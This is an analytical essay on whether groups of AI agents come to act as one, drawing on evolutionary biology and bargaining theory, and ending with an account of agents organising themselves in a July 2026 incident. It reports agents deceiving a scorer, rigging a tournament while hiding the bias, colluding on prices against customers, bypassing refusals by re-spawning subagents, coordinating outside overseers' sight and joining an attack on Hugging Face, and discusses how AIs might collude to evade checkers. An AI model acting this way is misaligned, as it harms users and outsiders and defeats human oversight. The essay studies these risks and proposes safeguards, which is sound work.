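Bourke argues that the first multicellular organisms had no conflict to resolve, because their cells were clones and the groups were so small that harmful mutations rarely arose. He adds that this was possible only because earlier transitions had controlled other conflicts, including those between genes in the same cell. As larger bodies evolved, cells divided many more times and accumulated mutations, some of which cause cancer. Controlling conflict between cells became important only at this stage.

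Insect colonies began as families rather than clones. If the queen mated only once, a worker is as closely related to its siblings as it would be to its own offspring, so it has no genetic reason to prefer leaving to breed. But each worker would still do better if it replaced a dying queen than if a sister did. Jacobus Boomsma, another evolutionary biologist, thinks conflict played a very limited role in the origin of such colonies, because they descend only from closed families in which no worker could mate with an outsider and take over. Bourke doubts this, because females of many solitary bees and wasps mate while still attached to a nest.

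Bourke also describes a feedback loop that could make a colony more unified. Less conflict makes a colony more productive, so it grows. In a larger colony, each worker has less chance of becoming queen and so less reason to fight over the position, which reduces conflict further. Something similar might happen in an AI collective if agents competed for a few senior roles, though most agents today have no such roles to compete for.

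In *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Ryan, Powers and Watson (2016) describe another way unification can reinforce itself. They argue that traits which align the interests of a group's parts can spread because they benefit those parts, shifting selection from the parts to the whole as a by-product. One example is a bottleneck, which leaves few heritable differences within each group and creates large ones between groups.

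The earlier example of two groups of ten shows how strong this effect can be. When each group had five cooperators, their share of the population fell from 0.500 to 0.444 in one generation. If each group instead grows from a single founder, one a cooperator and the other not, the first group contains only cooperators and the second none. Cooperators then leave 3.5 offspring each and non-cooperators leave 1, so the cooperators' share rises from 0.500 to 0.778. The effects of cooperating on offspring numbers follow the same rules in both cases, and only the way the groups form has changed.

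A developer might start every agent in a team from the same model and instructions just to avoid clashes. This would also leave fewer differences within the team for selection to act on, so most differences in performance would be between teams. An owner who kept the best teams would then be selecting for collective performance more effectively, without having planned to.

### What counts as relatedness among copies

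Two instances of a model have identical weights, but this may not amount to a relatedness of 1 in the sense that matters in biology. Howe and colleagues stress that relatedness matters at the gene that controls the trait in question. A new mutation exists in only one cell lineage, so at that gene the mutant is unrelated to its neighbours even if the rest of their genes match. Nearly identical cells can therefore be in serious conflict.

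Instructions can do to AI agents what such a mutation does to cells. In Anthropic's experiment with three target programming languages, a single differing instruction determined what the three copies fought over, so for this purpose they might as well have been unrelated. They could still have agreed on something that depends on training, such as refusing to help build a weapon. Because relatedness among AI agents varies by aim, it makes sense to assess it separately for each one.

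Differences in context also separate copies. Instances that start a job with the same instructions read different files, receive different messages and adopt different intermediate goals, much as cells in a growing body accumulate mutations. Fresh copies may have no conflict during a short job, but a long one gives them time to diverge. Restarting all the agents from a common summary works like a bottleneck because it discards whatever the separate instances had picked up.

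Copies that face the same situation tend to act alike. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, so at least 35% of all possible pairs matched. In a writers' workshop, several agents gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. When another group was asked to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Anthropic expects agents in real use to differ more than this, because they will have more varied instructions and will run on different models.

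Such similar agents failed to restrain themselves in two experiments, although Frank's model seems to imply that they would. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. Although the agents could talk, they settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. In the other experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

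The job queue closely resembles the shared resource in Frank's model, and the agents were almost as similar as possible, yet they overused it about as badly as unrelated competitors would. This is because similarity does not produce restraint by itself in the model. Restraint spreads over many generations because restrained individuals tend to live in restrained groups and so have more offspring. The experiment had no equivalent process. An agent that treats the others' behaviour as fixed will conclude that more requests improve its own chances, and if every copy reasons this way, they all flood the queue.

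Training could take the place of selection, but only if it rewards copies for what they achieve together, as selection did for the clone teams of simulated robots. Otherwise copies can learn to shirk, as in the earlier example of two agents. Under natural selection, a gene's success depends on all its copies, wherever they are, but designers choose what a training algorithm rewards.

Shared weights make unification easier for a developer who wants it, because one round of training changes every copy at once. They also weaken the protection that disunity provides, even when the copies don't cooperate, because copies that overlook the same danger will not warn each other about it.

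### Subagents as parts made from within

Most accounts of major transitions begin with separate individuals that join together. An orchestrator, by contrast, creates a subagent for a task. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers parts with this kind of origin in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). He calls a transition autogenic when a lineage produces a new component from within itself and comes to pass that component on.

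Rainey describes three possible outcomes for a component made in this way. It can remain a part or product of its maker, as duplicated genes and human tools do. It can break away and found an independent lineage, as a few cancers that spread between animals have done. Or it can become part of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole and passes its organisation on to its offspring. Only the third outcome makes a new individual. This depends on how reproduction and inheritance work, regardless of whether the parts came from inside or outside.

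Rainey writes about combinations of humans and AI, not subagents, but by his criteria an ordinary subagent remains a product of its maker. Like a liver cell, it has no future of its own to protect, which removes one common source of conflict. That could change if the subagent kept a memory between jobs, served its own customers or could start further copies of itself. It would also change if developers trained later models on records of successful subagents, because behaviour that helped a subagent look successful could then be passed on to those models.

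The team as a whole comes closer to Rainey's third outcome when somebody copies all of it, including how the orchestrator creates and instructs subagents. Each new team then inherits an organisation as well as a model. Rainey imagines something similar for businesses. Firms do not ordinarily reproduce, but if their routines, knowledge and decision-making were stored in portable AI systems, someone could copy these into new settings, where the copies would recruit new people. Competition could then favour the combinations that produced the most faithful descendants.

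He warns that making a component does not guarantee that its maker will stay in charge. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Humans could end up in a similar position with AI. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) notes that the paper does not predict such a transition.

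### Policing AI agents

Policing an AI collective takes little effort. An owner can block an action with a line of code, or stop an instance and start another within seconds. If c is close to zero in Frank's condition, policing is worthwhile at almost any relatedness below 1, so even teams of copies will probably have some policing. The agents don't have to volunteer for it, because the owner benefits directly and can impose it from outside. Frank treats a similar case as domestication, in which a powerful host controls competition among the smaller organisms living inside it.

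Such policing could weaken the protection that disunity provides, depending on which behavior it suppresses. An agent that sabotages a teammate and an agent that refuses to join an attack both delay the group's work, so a rule against delaying work would stop both.

Permissions limit what each agent can do. In Anthropic's language experiment, all three agents had enough server access to disable one another's accounts. One instance of Mythos Preview reasoned that revoking its rivals' access might harm real colleagues, but might be better than an endless fight that made the system unusable. Revoking their access would have been an act of policing, but it would also have won that instance the contest. If only one agent had been able to change the live server, the others could not have fought over it in this way.

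Such a limit removes conflict without affecting what any agent thinks or reports. But if permissions also hide the rest of the team's work, an agent cannot object to the overall plan. The GTG-1002 hackers relied on this ignorance. An owner who wants agents to still be able to object could restrict what they can change, but let them read the whole plan and contact a person outside the team.

Reviewers check an agent's work before the team uses it. Their mistakes matter when real conflict is rare, as the honeybee figures suggest. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 actions would harm a teammate, and a reviewer blocks 98% of those and 5% of the rest. It would block about 20 harmful actions and 49 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be mistakes. An agent can usually redo rejected code, much as a queen can lay another egg. But a warning that a reviewer rejects as irrelevant may be lost for good,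 because the agent that gave it has no reason to think repeating it would help. Reviewers therefore threaten dissent mainly when they judge objections by the same standard as finished work.

A monitor that raises an alarm when agents depart from the team's plan would flag an agent that refused to take part in a harmful plan, but might miss the plan itself if every agent followed it. A monitor that looks for harm to outsiders would flag the plan rather than the refusal, which is useful when no agent objects. It helps if this monitor comes from a different model family, as Anderson recommends. Frank's deep-sea fish example also applies to monitors. If agents learn to compete harder because a monitor blocks most of the damage, they may do far more harm when it fails.

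Arbitration settles a dispute by letting someone outside it decide, as the arbiter agent did in Anthropic's search for security flaws. It needn't suppress anything if someone records the rejected findings and the reasons for rejecting them. It works less well if the arbiter sees only the group's summary, since groups of agents often leave out facts that only one member knows.

An arbiter can also harm people outside the dispute. If two of the colluding sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment had disagreed over who served which customers, an arbiter that found a settlement acceptable to both would have strengthened the cartel by removing the competition that kept prices down. An arbiter protects outsiders only if it is instructed to consider them.

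Replacing troublesome agents is the most severe of these methods. Frank's model of ostracism, in which cooperators expel selfish members after a first round, predicts that expulsion spreads more readily when it takes few resources and when the group's future matters more to its members. Replacing an AI instance also takes few resources, and the group doesn't lose a worker because a new copy takes over. This is an efficient repair if the old instance was sabotaging its teammates.

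If a subagent refuses to do something harmful, the orchestrator can try again with another instance. Suppose each new subagent has an independent 90% chance of refusing. The chance that 20 in a row refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the orchestrator will probably find one that agrees. Similarity between copies helps prevent this, because if they all decide alike, a second copy will refuse for the same reason as the first. But the orchestrator can also reword the request, which changes the context and may change the decision.

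Developers could prevent this by having the system save each refusal where the orchestrator cannot delete it, pass it on to every replacement given the same task, and alert a person after a certain number of refusals. The owner could still replace a faulty agent in seconds, but the orchestrator could no longer remove an objection by replacing the agent that raised it.

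## Exploitation and bargaining: how conflicting parts come to act as one

An owner can push agents toward unity by training, copying or policing them, but agents that keep different aims may also come to act as one because division leaves them worse off. An outsider can take money from a group that keeps reversing its choices, and a group whose members never reach a bargain misses gains that all of them would welcome. These two pressures lead to different amounts of unity.

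### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose three agents run a service together and have to choose a storage provider, X, Y or Z. They decide by majority vote and pay from a joint budget.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Agent 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Agent 3 | Z | X | Y |

Three agents can each have a consistent ranking of X, Y and Z while two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences then form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

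A broker can make money from this. The group starts with X, and the broker offers to replace it with Z for a fee of 1 unit. Agents 2 and 3 vote for the swap. The broker then offers to replace Z with Y for another unit, and agents 1 and 2 vote for it. Finally, the broker offers to replace Y with X for a third unit, and agents 1 and 3 vote for it. The group now has the provider it started with and is 3 units poorer. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. Each agent voted for two of the three swaps, and each vote made sense on its own if the agent valued the improvement at more than the fee.

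Cycles are the exception. If all rankings were equally likely, three agents choosing among three options by majority vote would produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%. The chance rises with the number of options, but copies of one model often rank options alike, which makes cycles rarer. Even without a broker, a group with a cycle can lose resources if each change of plan wastes work.

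One remedy is to make one agent a dictator. If agent 1 alone decides, the group keeps X and the broker earns nothing. Teams with an orchestrator already work roughly like this. The group acts consistently even though the other agents keep their own preferences and don't share a goal. However, it will keep X even if agent 1 hardly cares and the others care a great deal.

Another remedy is for the group to refuse any option that a majority ranks below something it has already given up. The group would still swap X for Z, but would then refuse Y because a majority prefers X to Y. It would lose only 1 unit and end with Z, which a majority prefers to X. A rule that only banned going back to X would do worse, since the group would end with Y and lose 2 units.

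The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects to a similar policy for single agents. He argues that an agent has no reason to reject a current offer just because it could once have had an option that is now gone. Such a policy is also hard for teams of AI agents to follow in practice, because instances often stop running when a task ends, and a new team without a record of the earlier swaps would accept Y.

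The group could instead give every agent a veto. Each of the broker's swaps makes one agent worse off, and that agent would block it, so the group would keep what it has. The drawback is that the outcome depends on where the group happened to start.

### Committees without a complete ranking

A group with vetoes can be safe from money pumps without ever deciding what it wants overall. John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, uses the example of a committee that orders pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both have to approve any change. Give each pizza a score for each member:

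| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a change only if it lowers neither score. It will go from plain to any other pizza, and from one topping to both, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. Because it never pays for a change that lowers either score, no one can lead it through a series of trades back to where it started. It has no preference between the two single toppings and keeps whichever one it has.

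*Why Subagents?* argues that a committee of this kind, with enough members, can represent any preferences that contain no cycles over a finite set of options. A financial market is a large-scale example. Traders accept only deals that suit them, so outsiders find it hard to make easy money from the market. But what the market as a whole will buy depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on past trades.

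The threat of exploitation therefore pushes AI collectives only weakly toward unity. It gives a group a reason to stop cycling through the same options, but vetoes stop the cycling as well as a common goal does.

### Trading away the vetoes

Vetoes can also block changes that would leave everyone better off in the long run. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) distinguishes two standards. A group meets the weaker standard if nobody can pump money out of it, and the stronger one if it also takes every certain gain. One speaker thinks real groups rarely meet the stronger standard, while the other expects any market with sufficiently competent traders to meet it.

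Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author, David, argue that members with vetoes have a reason to sign contracts that make the group behave like a single agent. In their example, which again involves pizza, two buyers will receive random offers to swap their pizza for another, and both must agree to each swap.

| Topping | John's score | David's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
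| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may miss a chance to get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before any swaps are offered, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto.

Suppose the contract changes the result from mushroom to anchovy in 10% of cases, and from anchovy to pepperoni in another 10%. Anchovy is then as common as before, and 10% of results have in effect moved from mushroom to pepperoni. Both buyers gain 0.1 points on average. If one kind of swap would otherwise happen more often than the other, the buyers can draw lots beforehand to decide which concessions apply, with the odds set so that neither loses.

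After such a contract, the pair has a complete ranking and acts as if it had a single goal. But John still likes pepperoni best of these three and David still likes anchovy best, so the contract gives them a common interest without giving them the same goals.

The argument is informal, and *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges several gaps. The buyers may expect different offers and so disagree about which odds are fair, or negotiations may break down. The buyers must also think ahead when they sign the contract, even though they judge each later swap only by the pizza in front of them. Wentworth and his co-author suggest that a designer, evolution or training could supply this foresight from outside.

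Safety depends on which vetoes agents would trade away. Suppose an agent scores a harmful plan at −1,000, and its teammates can offer it help with its own work that is worth 5. It would reject a contract that always let the plan go ahead. But it would gain from one that let the plan go ahead with a probability of 0.4%, because its expected loss would be only 4. Bargaining can therefore lead an agent that strongly dislikes harm to accept some risk of it, unless the agent treats harm as absolutely prohibited. Elliot Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences, like those of the pizza committees, to build AI systems that let people shut them down. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that this will not work unless someone finds a way around the argument about contracts.

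### A compromise between two goals

The economist John Harsanyi worked out what a joint goal has to look like. Suppose that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, consistently maximises expected utility, a numerical measure of how good outcomes are by its own standards. Suppose also that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. Then the group must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities, which for two members is

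w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the members' utilities, and w₁ and w₂ are weights, neither of them negative.

The reason can be seen on a graph where each available plan is a point and each axis measures one member's expected utility. If the group can choose between plans at random, it can also reach any point on a line between two plans, so the points fill a region without dents. The plans on the upper right edge are those where one member can't do better without the other doing worse. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives the weights for which that plan is best. The theorem doesn't determine which weights are fair, so the members still have to bargain over them.

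*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that fixed weights are not good enough when the parties sharing a machine, such as two nations, two companies or a couple, also have different beliefs. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. With equal weights, giving one of them the whole cake scores 15 and splitting it evenly scores 20, so the robot splits it.

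Now suppose that the cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Alice is 90% sure that it will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Both would rather bet than share, because if Alice gets the whole cake on red and Bob gets it on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 instead of the 20 they would expect from sharing. No robot with fixed weights can do as well for both of them by their own estimates.

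Critch proved that any policy that cannot be improved for one party without costing the other chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂]

- w₁ and w₂ are the weights that the parties start with.
- P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that each party gave in advance to what the machine has observed, given the machine's own past actions.
- E₁[U₁] and E₂[U₂] are the utilities that each party, using its own beliefs, expects from the action.

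The machine thus gives more weight to the goals of whichever party predicts its observations better. In the cake example, equal starting weights change like this:

| What the robot sees | Alice's new weight | Bob's new weight | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 90% | 10% | Alice gets the whole cake |
| Green | 10% | 90% | Bob gets the whole cake |

Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which the parties share the same beliefs, so their weights stay fixed. Otherwise, even small differences in accuracy add up. Suppose one party gave a probability of 60% to each event the machine observes, and the other gave 50%. Weights that started equal would shift to about 86 to 14 after 10 events and 97 to 3 after 20. A machine that began as a compromise would then serve one party's goal almost exclusively. Both parties would have agreed to this at the outset because each trusted its own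 predictions.

The losing party will have good reason to regret the deal later, so the deal has to be enforced somehow. Critch assumes that the machine carries out the agreed policy and that the parties already know one another's beliefs. He lists problems that a real negotiation would have to solve, including how to determine what each side could get without a deal, how to trade private information, and how to stop the parties from lying about their beliefs and goals.

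### The case for cheap coordination

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve these problems easily. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, and he doubts that people could stay safe by setting such agents against one another. He thinks that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, they would obviously cooperate with each other but not with us.

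In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants staples, while another checks the designs for danger and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit itself to give half the universe to any checker that let its designs through. If the checker could verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it would gain by approving a dangerous design. In another version, the designer needs no such commitment because its design contains a new superintelligence, and the checker can see that this superintelligence would divide the universe between the two AIs.

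Wei Dai had made a more economic argument much earlier in *trade or merge?* (2008), which compared AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have higher agency costs, the losses that occur when managers pursue their own interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AI systems than to companies. Two systems could create a third to act for both, and unlike a manager, it need not have private interests.

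In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai describes how two AIs might merge by combining their utility functions, much as in Harsanyi's formula. Hanson had hoped that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace through laws that also protected humans. Dai thinks this hope is likely to fail, because merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace. He also warns that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that does not. If merging is an advantage, the AI that allows this will be at a disadvantage, and so will an agent that keeps an absolute veto on harmful plans.

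### What a deal between AI systems needs

Yudkowsky's first example depends on verification, which he says human-level intelligences cannot do. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights and on its context, and no one can yet tell from reading them whether the model will keep a promise. Copies of one model should find verification easier because they share weights, but they can't see one another's instructions. In Anthropic's experiment with three target languages, even identical copies mistook each other for saboteurs.

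A deal also has to last, and an agent that intends to keep its word can't stop its owner from rewriting its instructions or replacing the model. Agents could avoid this problem by putting the agreement into software that transfers the agreed resources automatically, or by building the joint system that Dai describes. Either way, they would need control over resources that their owners cannot easily take back, and ordinary subagents do not have that control.

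Private information can prevent worthwhile deals even between clever bargainers. A seller who would accept 4 and a buyer who would pay 6 should make a deal, but each does better by pretending to be harder to please, so they may fail to agree. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under general conditions, no voluntary trading scheme can give both sides an incentive to be honest and also complete every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. AI systems could escape this result if they could reliably inspect one another and learn what each would accept. Easy coordination therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems become able to verify one another's private information.

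Even with inspection, the systems would still have to agree on how to divide the gains. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, warns that bargaining could fail catastrophically even between systems that do what their developers want, and that people can't safely leave the problem to the systems. Suppose two systems have 10 units to divide. One insists on equal shares, which would give it 5. The other insists on shares in proportion to contribution, which would give it 7, so together they demand 12. Greater intelligence doesn't settle which rule is correct, and each system may have a reason to refuse offers it considers unfair, because others could exploit a system that accepts anything.

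The systems could first try to agree on a rule, but each rule favours one side, so choosing one is another bargaining problem of the same kind. Torges compares the danger to the Cuban missile crisis, when neither government wanted a nuclear war but they came close to one. He concedes that reasonable systems might settle on a rule by discussion, though nothing guarantees that developers will produce such systems.

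Such clashes should be more common between systems developed separately, because training tends to adapt each system to the partners it trained with. Torges points to similar differences between human cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students were usually between 42% and 48% of the sum, but across 15 small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. Bargaining may therefore unite agents built on a single model long before it unites agents from rival developers.

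Developers may also prefer to keep their systems separate. They could avoid conflict between their AIs either by making separate systems compatible or by building one joint system. Torges thinks a joint system would be better for the world, since the AIs would not have to bargain. But its developers would have to merge teams and set up a shared administration, and they would still have to agree on how much weight the system gives each side's goals. Compatible systems need much less supervision, because a developer that abandons a shared standard also harms itself.

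Torges knows of no case in which organisations merged or built a single system just to solve a coordination problem of this type. They normally agree on standards instead. When countries did build something together, as with Concorde or the CERN physics laboratory, they mainly wanted to share the cost. He considers this weak evidence against a joint system, and he would expect one if only a few private developers were involved and they cared strongly about the stakes.

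This counts against Dai's prediction only while developers decide whether AI systems merge. Separate systems with compatible rules could also coordinate very well without sharing a goal, and that may be enough to remove the protection people hoped to get from rivalry between the systems.

### Truces and tournaments

Current models already make some bargains without any of these safeguards. In the language experiment, three copies of one model had incompatible instructions. Anthropic let each episode run for up to four hours and sorted the outcomes into four kinds.

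| Ending | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on how to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on at the end |

Episodes ended in a truce 98% of the time with Mythos 5, and some did with other models. In many of these episodes, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in written notes, removed the harmful programs they had made and asked a person to step in.

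Greater capability did not simply make models more peaceful, since even Mythos-class agents often used force before they made peace. Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor good behaviour by individual agents automatically produces coordination. It suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers how the others see the situation, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do.

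In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a tournament comparing how well the program ran in each language, with the winner keeping the server. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing tests for that reason. It won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

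The losers traded away their vetoes much as the pizza buyers did. Being able to check the measurements was apparently enough for them, even though they couldn't verify the Rust agent's motives. Anthropic describes no outside power that would have forced them to honour the result. All three were copies of one model with nothing at stake beyond their instructions, so systems from rival developers that had more to lose might not give in as easily.

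The 98% figure counts both a tournament and a request for human help as truces, so it doesn't show how often people would have kept the final say. Users learn from a request for help that their instructions conflict, but if the agents settle the matter among themselves, as in a tournament, the users may discover only later that their agents have agreed to do something else.

### Bargains at a customer's expense

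The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game needed even less negotiation. As early as the first round, one agent warned that a price war would hurt everyone and offered to divide up the market, whereas in textbook theory sellers of identical goods undercut one another until the price falls to cost.

A simple calculation shows why such an arrangement can hold without a contract. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of π in every round, and δ is the chance that another round follows. If one seller undercuts the rest, it takes nearly all of π once, and the others then cut their prices to cost for good. Keeping to the high price pays if

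π / (n × (1 − δ)) ≥ π, which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Collusion can last only if the chance of another round is at least 67% with three sellers, or 87.5% with eight. The market also had features that deals between AI systems usually lack. Sellers could check one another's prices in public listings and punish a cheat in future rounds, and because they all paid the same wholesale prices, they had little private information to hide. This may be why they could collude even without a private channel.

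The calculation shows that collusion can be profitable, but not that the agents reasoned this way. Anthropic attributes the collusion to the agents' similarity, because agents that act alike can stop competing in the way that normally drives prices down. But similar agents can also all defect, as they did in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma.

The sellers coordinated without superhuman intelligence or access to each other's code, so some kinds of coordination are possible without meeting Yudkowsky's verification requirement. The result also resembles what he fears on a small scale, because the sellers cooperated at the expense of people outside the deal. To keep them competing, an owner could hide their prices from each other, give them different costs or use models from different developers. Anthropic's results show only that removing their private channel was not enough to make them compete.

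## Agents that organise themselves: the case of July 2026

The OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had no authorised way to communicate, and OpenAI intended each to work alone on its own test. But about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 later joined the attack. Nobody had designed this group or given its members roles, so it is the best evidence so far on whether separate agents unite by themselves.

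### What the investigators could see

Two staff from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. By the third visit they had about 1,300, most of them from a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check this collection, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in it.

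The collection is therefore nearly complete for the board, but it leaves out agents that never reached it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the board's members were a small minority of them.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol, and nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. METR found that Sol often adopted the outlook of the agent it was reading about, and warns that Sol may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. The message counts are probably more reliable than the accounts of why agents acted as they did.

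OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential details from the report. METR says the report marks every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

### From a blocked task to a common project

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Some of the programs cannot be broken into this way, which the test's makers had not intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that solves its task has little need of others. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join, and an agent that gives up early is unlikely to find the others.

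The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed traces of other agents working at the same time, so it left a short message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. That agent didn't realise its message had prompted the others, and reasoned that many agents must have discovered messaging simultaneously.

It was partly right. Other agents in the same tests had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, and agents in training had been leaving one another notes since May. Copies of one model that face the same problem can evidently find the same solution independently. METR also often saw newcomers understand messages that seemed too terse to make sense without context, perhaps because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

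At first, agents mostly asked for help with their own tasks, and some with identical tasks formed teams. But a solution to one task helped only the few agents working on that task. The agents soon turned to a problem they all shared, the automated scorer that would grade them. If they could deceive it, every agent with an impossible task would benefit. By July 10, most messages concerned joint projects of this kind.

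Much of this work rested on the agents' belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so hundreds of agents had spent days on an obstacle that did not exist. Having more members did not help the group discover the mistake, because they had all drawn the same conclusion from the same published description of the test.

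The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information about the scorer. METR had Sol classify the apparent reasons of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and these were the main ones:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
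| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they hoped to find something useful for their own tests, and only about a fifth joined to help the others.

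### A coordinator, owners and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the founder but a much larger compute budget. The founder gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer reasoned that it should delegate rather than take on everything itself, and it became the group's main coordinator.

METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on July 9 to around 5% on July 11, though these figures are uncertain because they combine two ways of counting assignments. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

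That is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but other agents made most of the assignments. Other agents also took charge of the attack and divided the attackers into "lanes". The agents that this agent instructed followed it by choice. It had not created them and could not replace them, so it had less power than an ordinary orchestrator.

The group developed rules for sharing files and systems. Agents could use a HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and a VETO to block a proposal. The agent in charge of a project or shared file was called its owner. In one team, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it restored the file, and the owner later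 thanked it.

The rules didn't always work this well. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, but none did. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and wondered whether this was careless or hostile. The coordinator complained that agents were duplicating too much work.

New practices spread by imitation. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. A few hours later another agent set one up, apparently independently, because the main list had become too crowded. Others copied it, and one of the later mailboxes collected 124 entries. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign messages with cryptographic keys so that readers could check who had written them. At least 19 agents did so, in 429 messages. The agents had introduced this simple form of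 policing themselves, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

METR could not tell how much this coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By July 13, the agents had still not found a general way to deceive the scorer they imagined.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some projects needed information that an agent could get only by risking its own run, for example by trying something that could crash its system, or by finishing early so that others could learn from what happened next. A lone agent would gain nothing from such an experiment, because its run would be over before it could use the result.

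The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and also approached agents that called themselves "poisoned", meaning they had already seen an answer in a way they thought the scorer would punish. One early volunteer announced a dangerous test and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning the group not to repeat the test.

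Some volunteers needed persuading. One agent promised to take part because it thought it should obey the collective, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose and that the result "saves hundreds". The reluctant agent reasoned about fairness and the value to others. It seems to have gone ahead, though METR could not confirm this. An agent with a very large remaining budget also gave in after deciding that its own prospects might already be close to zero. But the agent that had invented one type of experiment withdrew from its own attempt because it judged the risk to its task too high for the small benefit.

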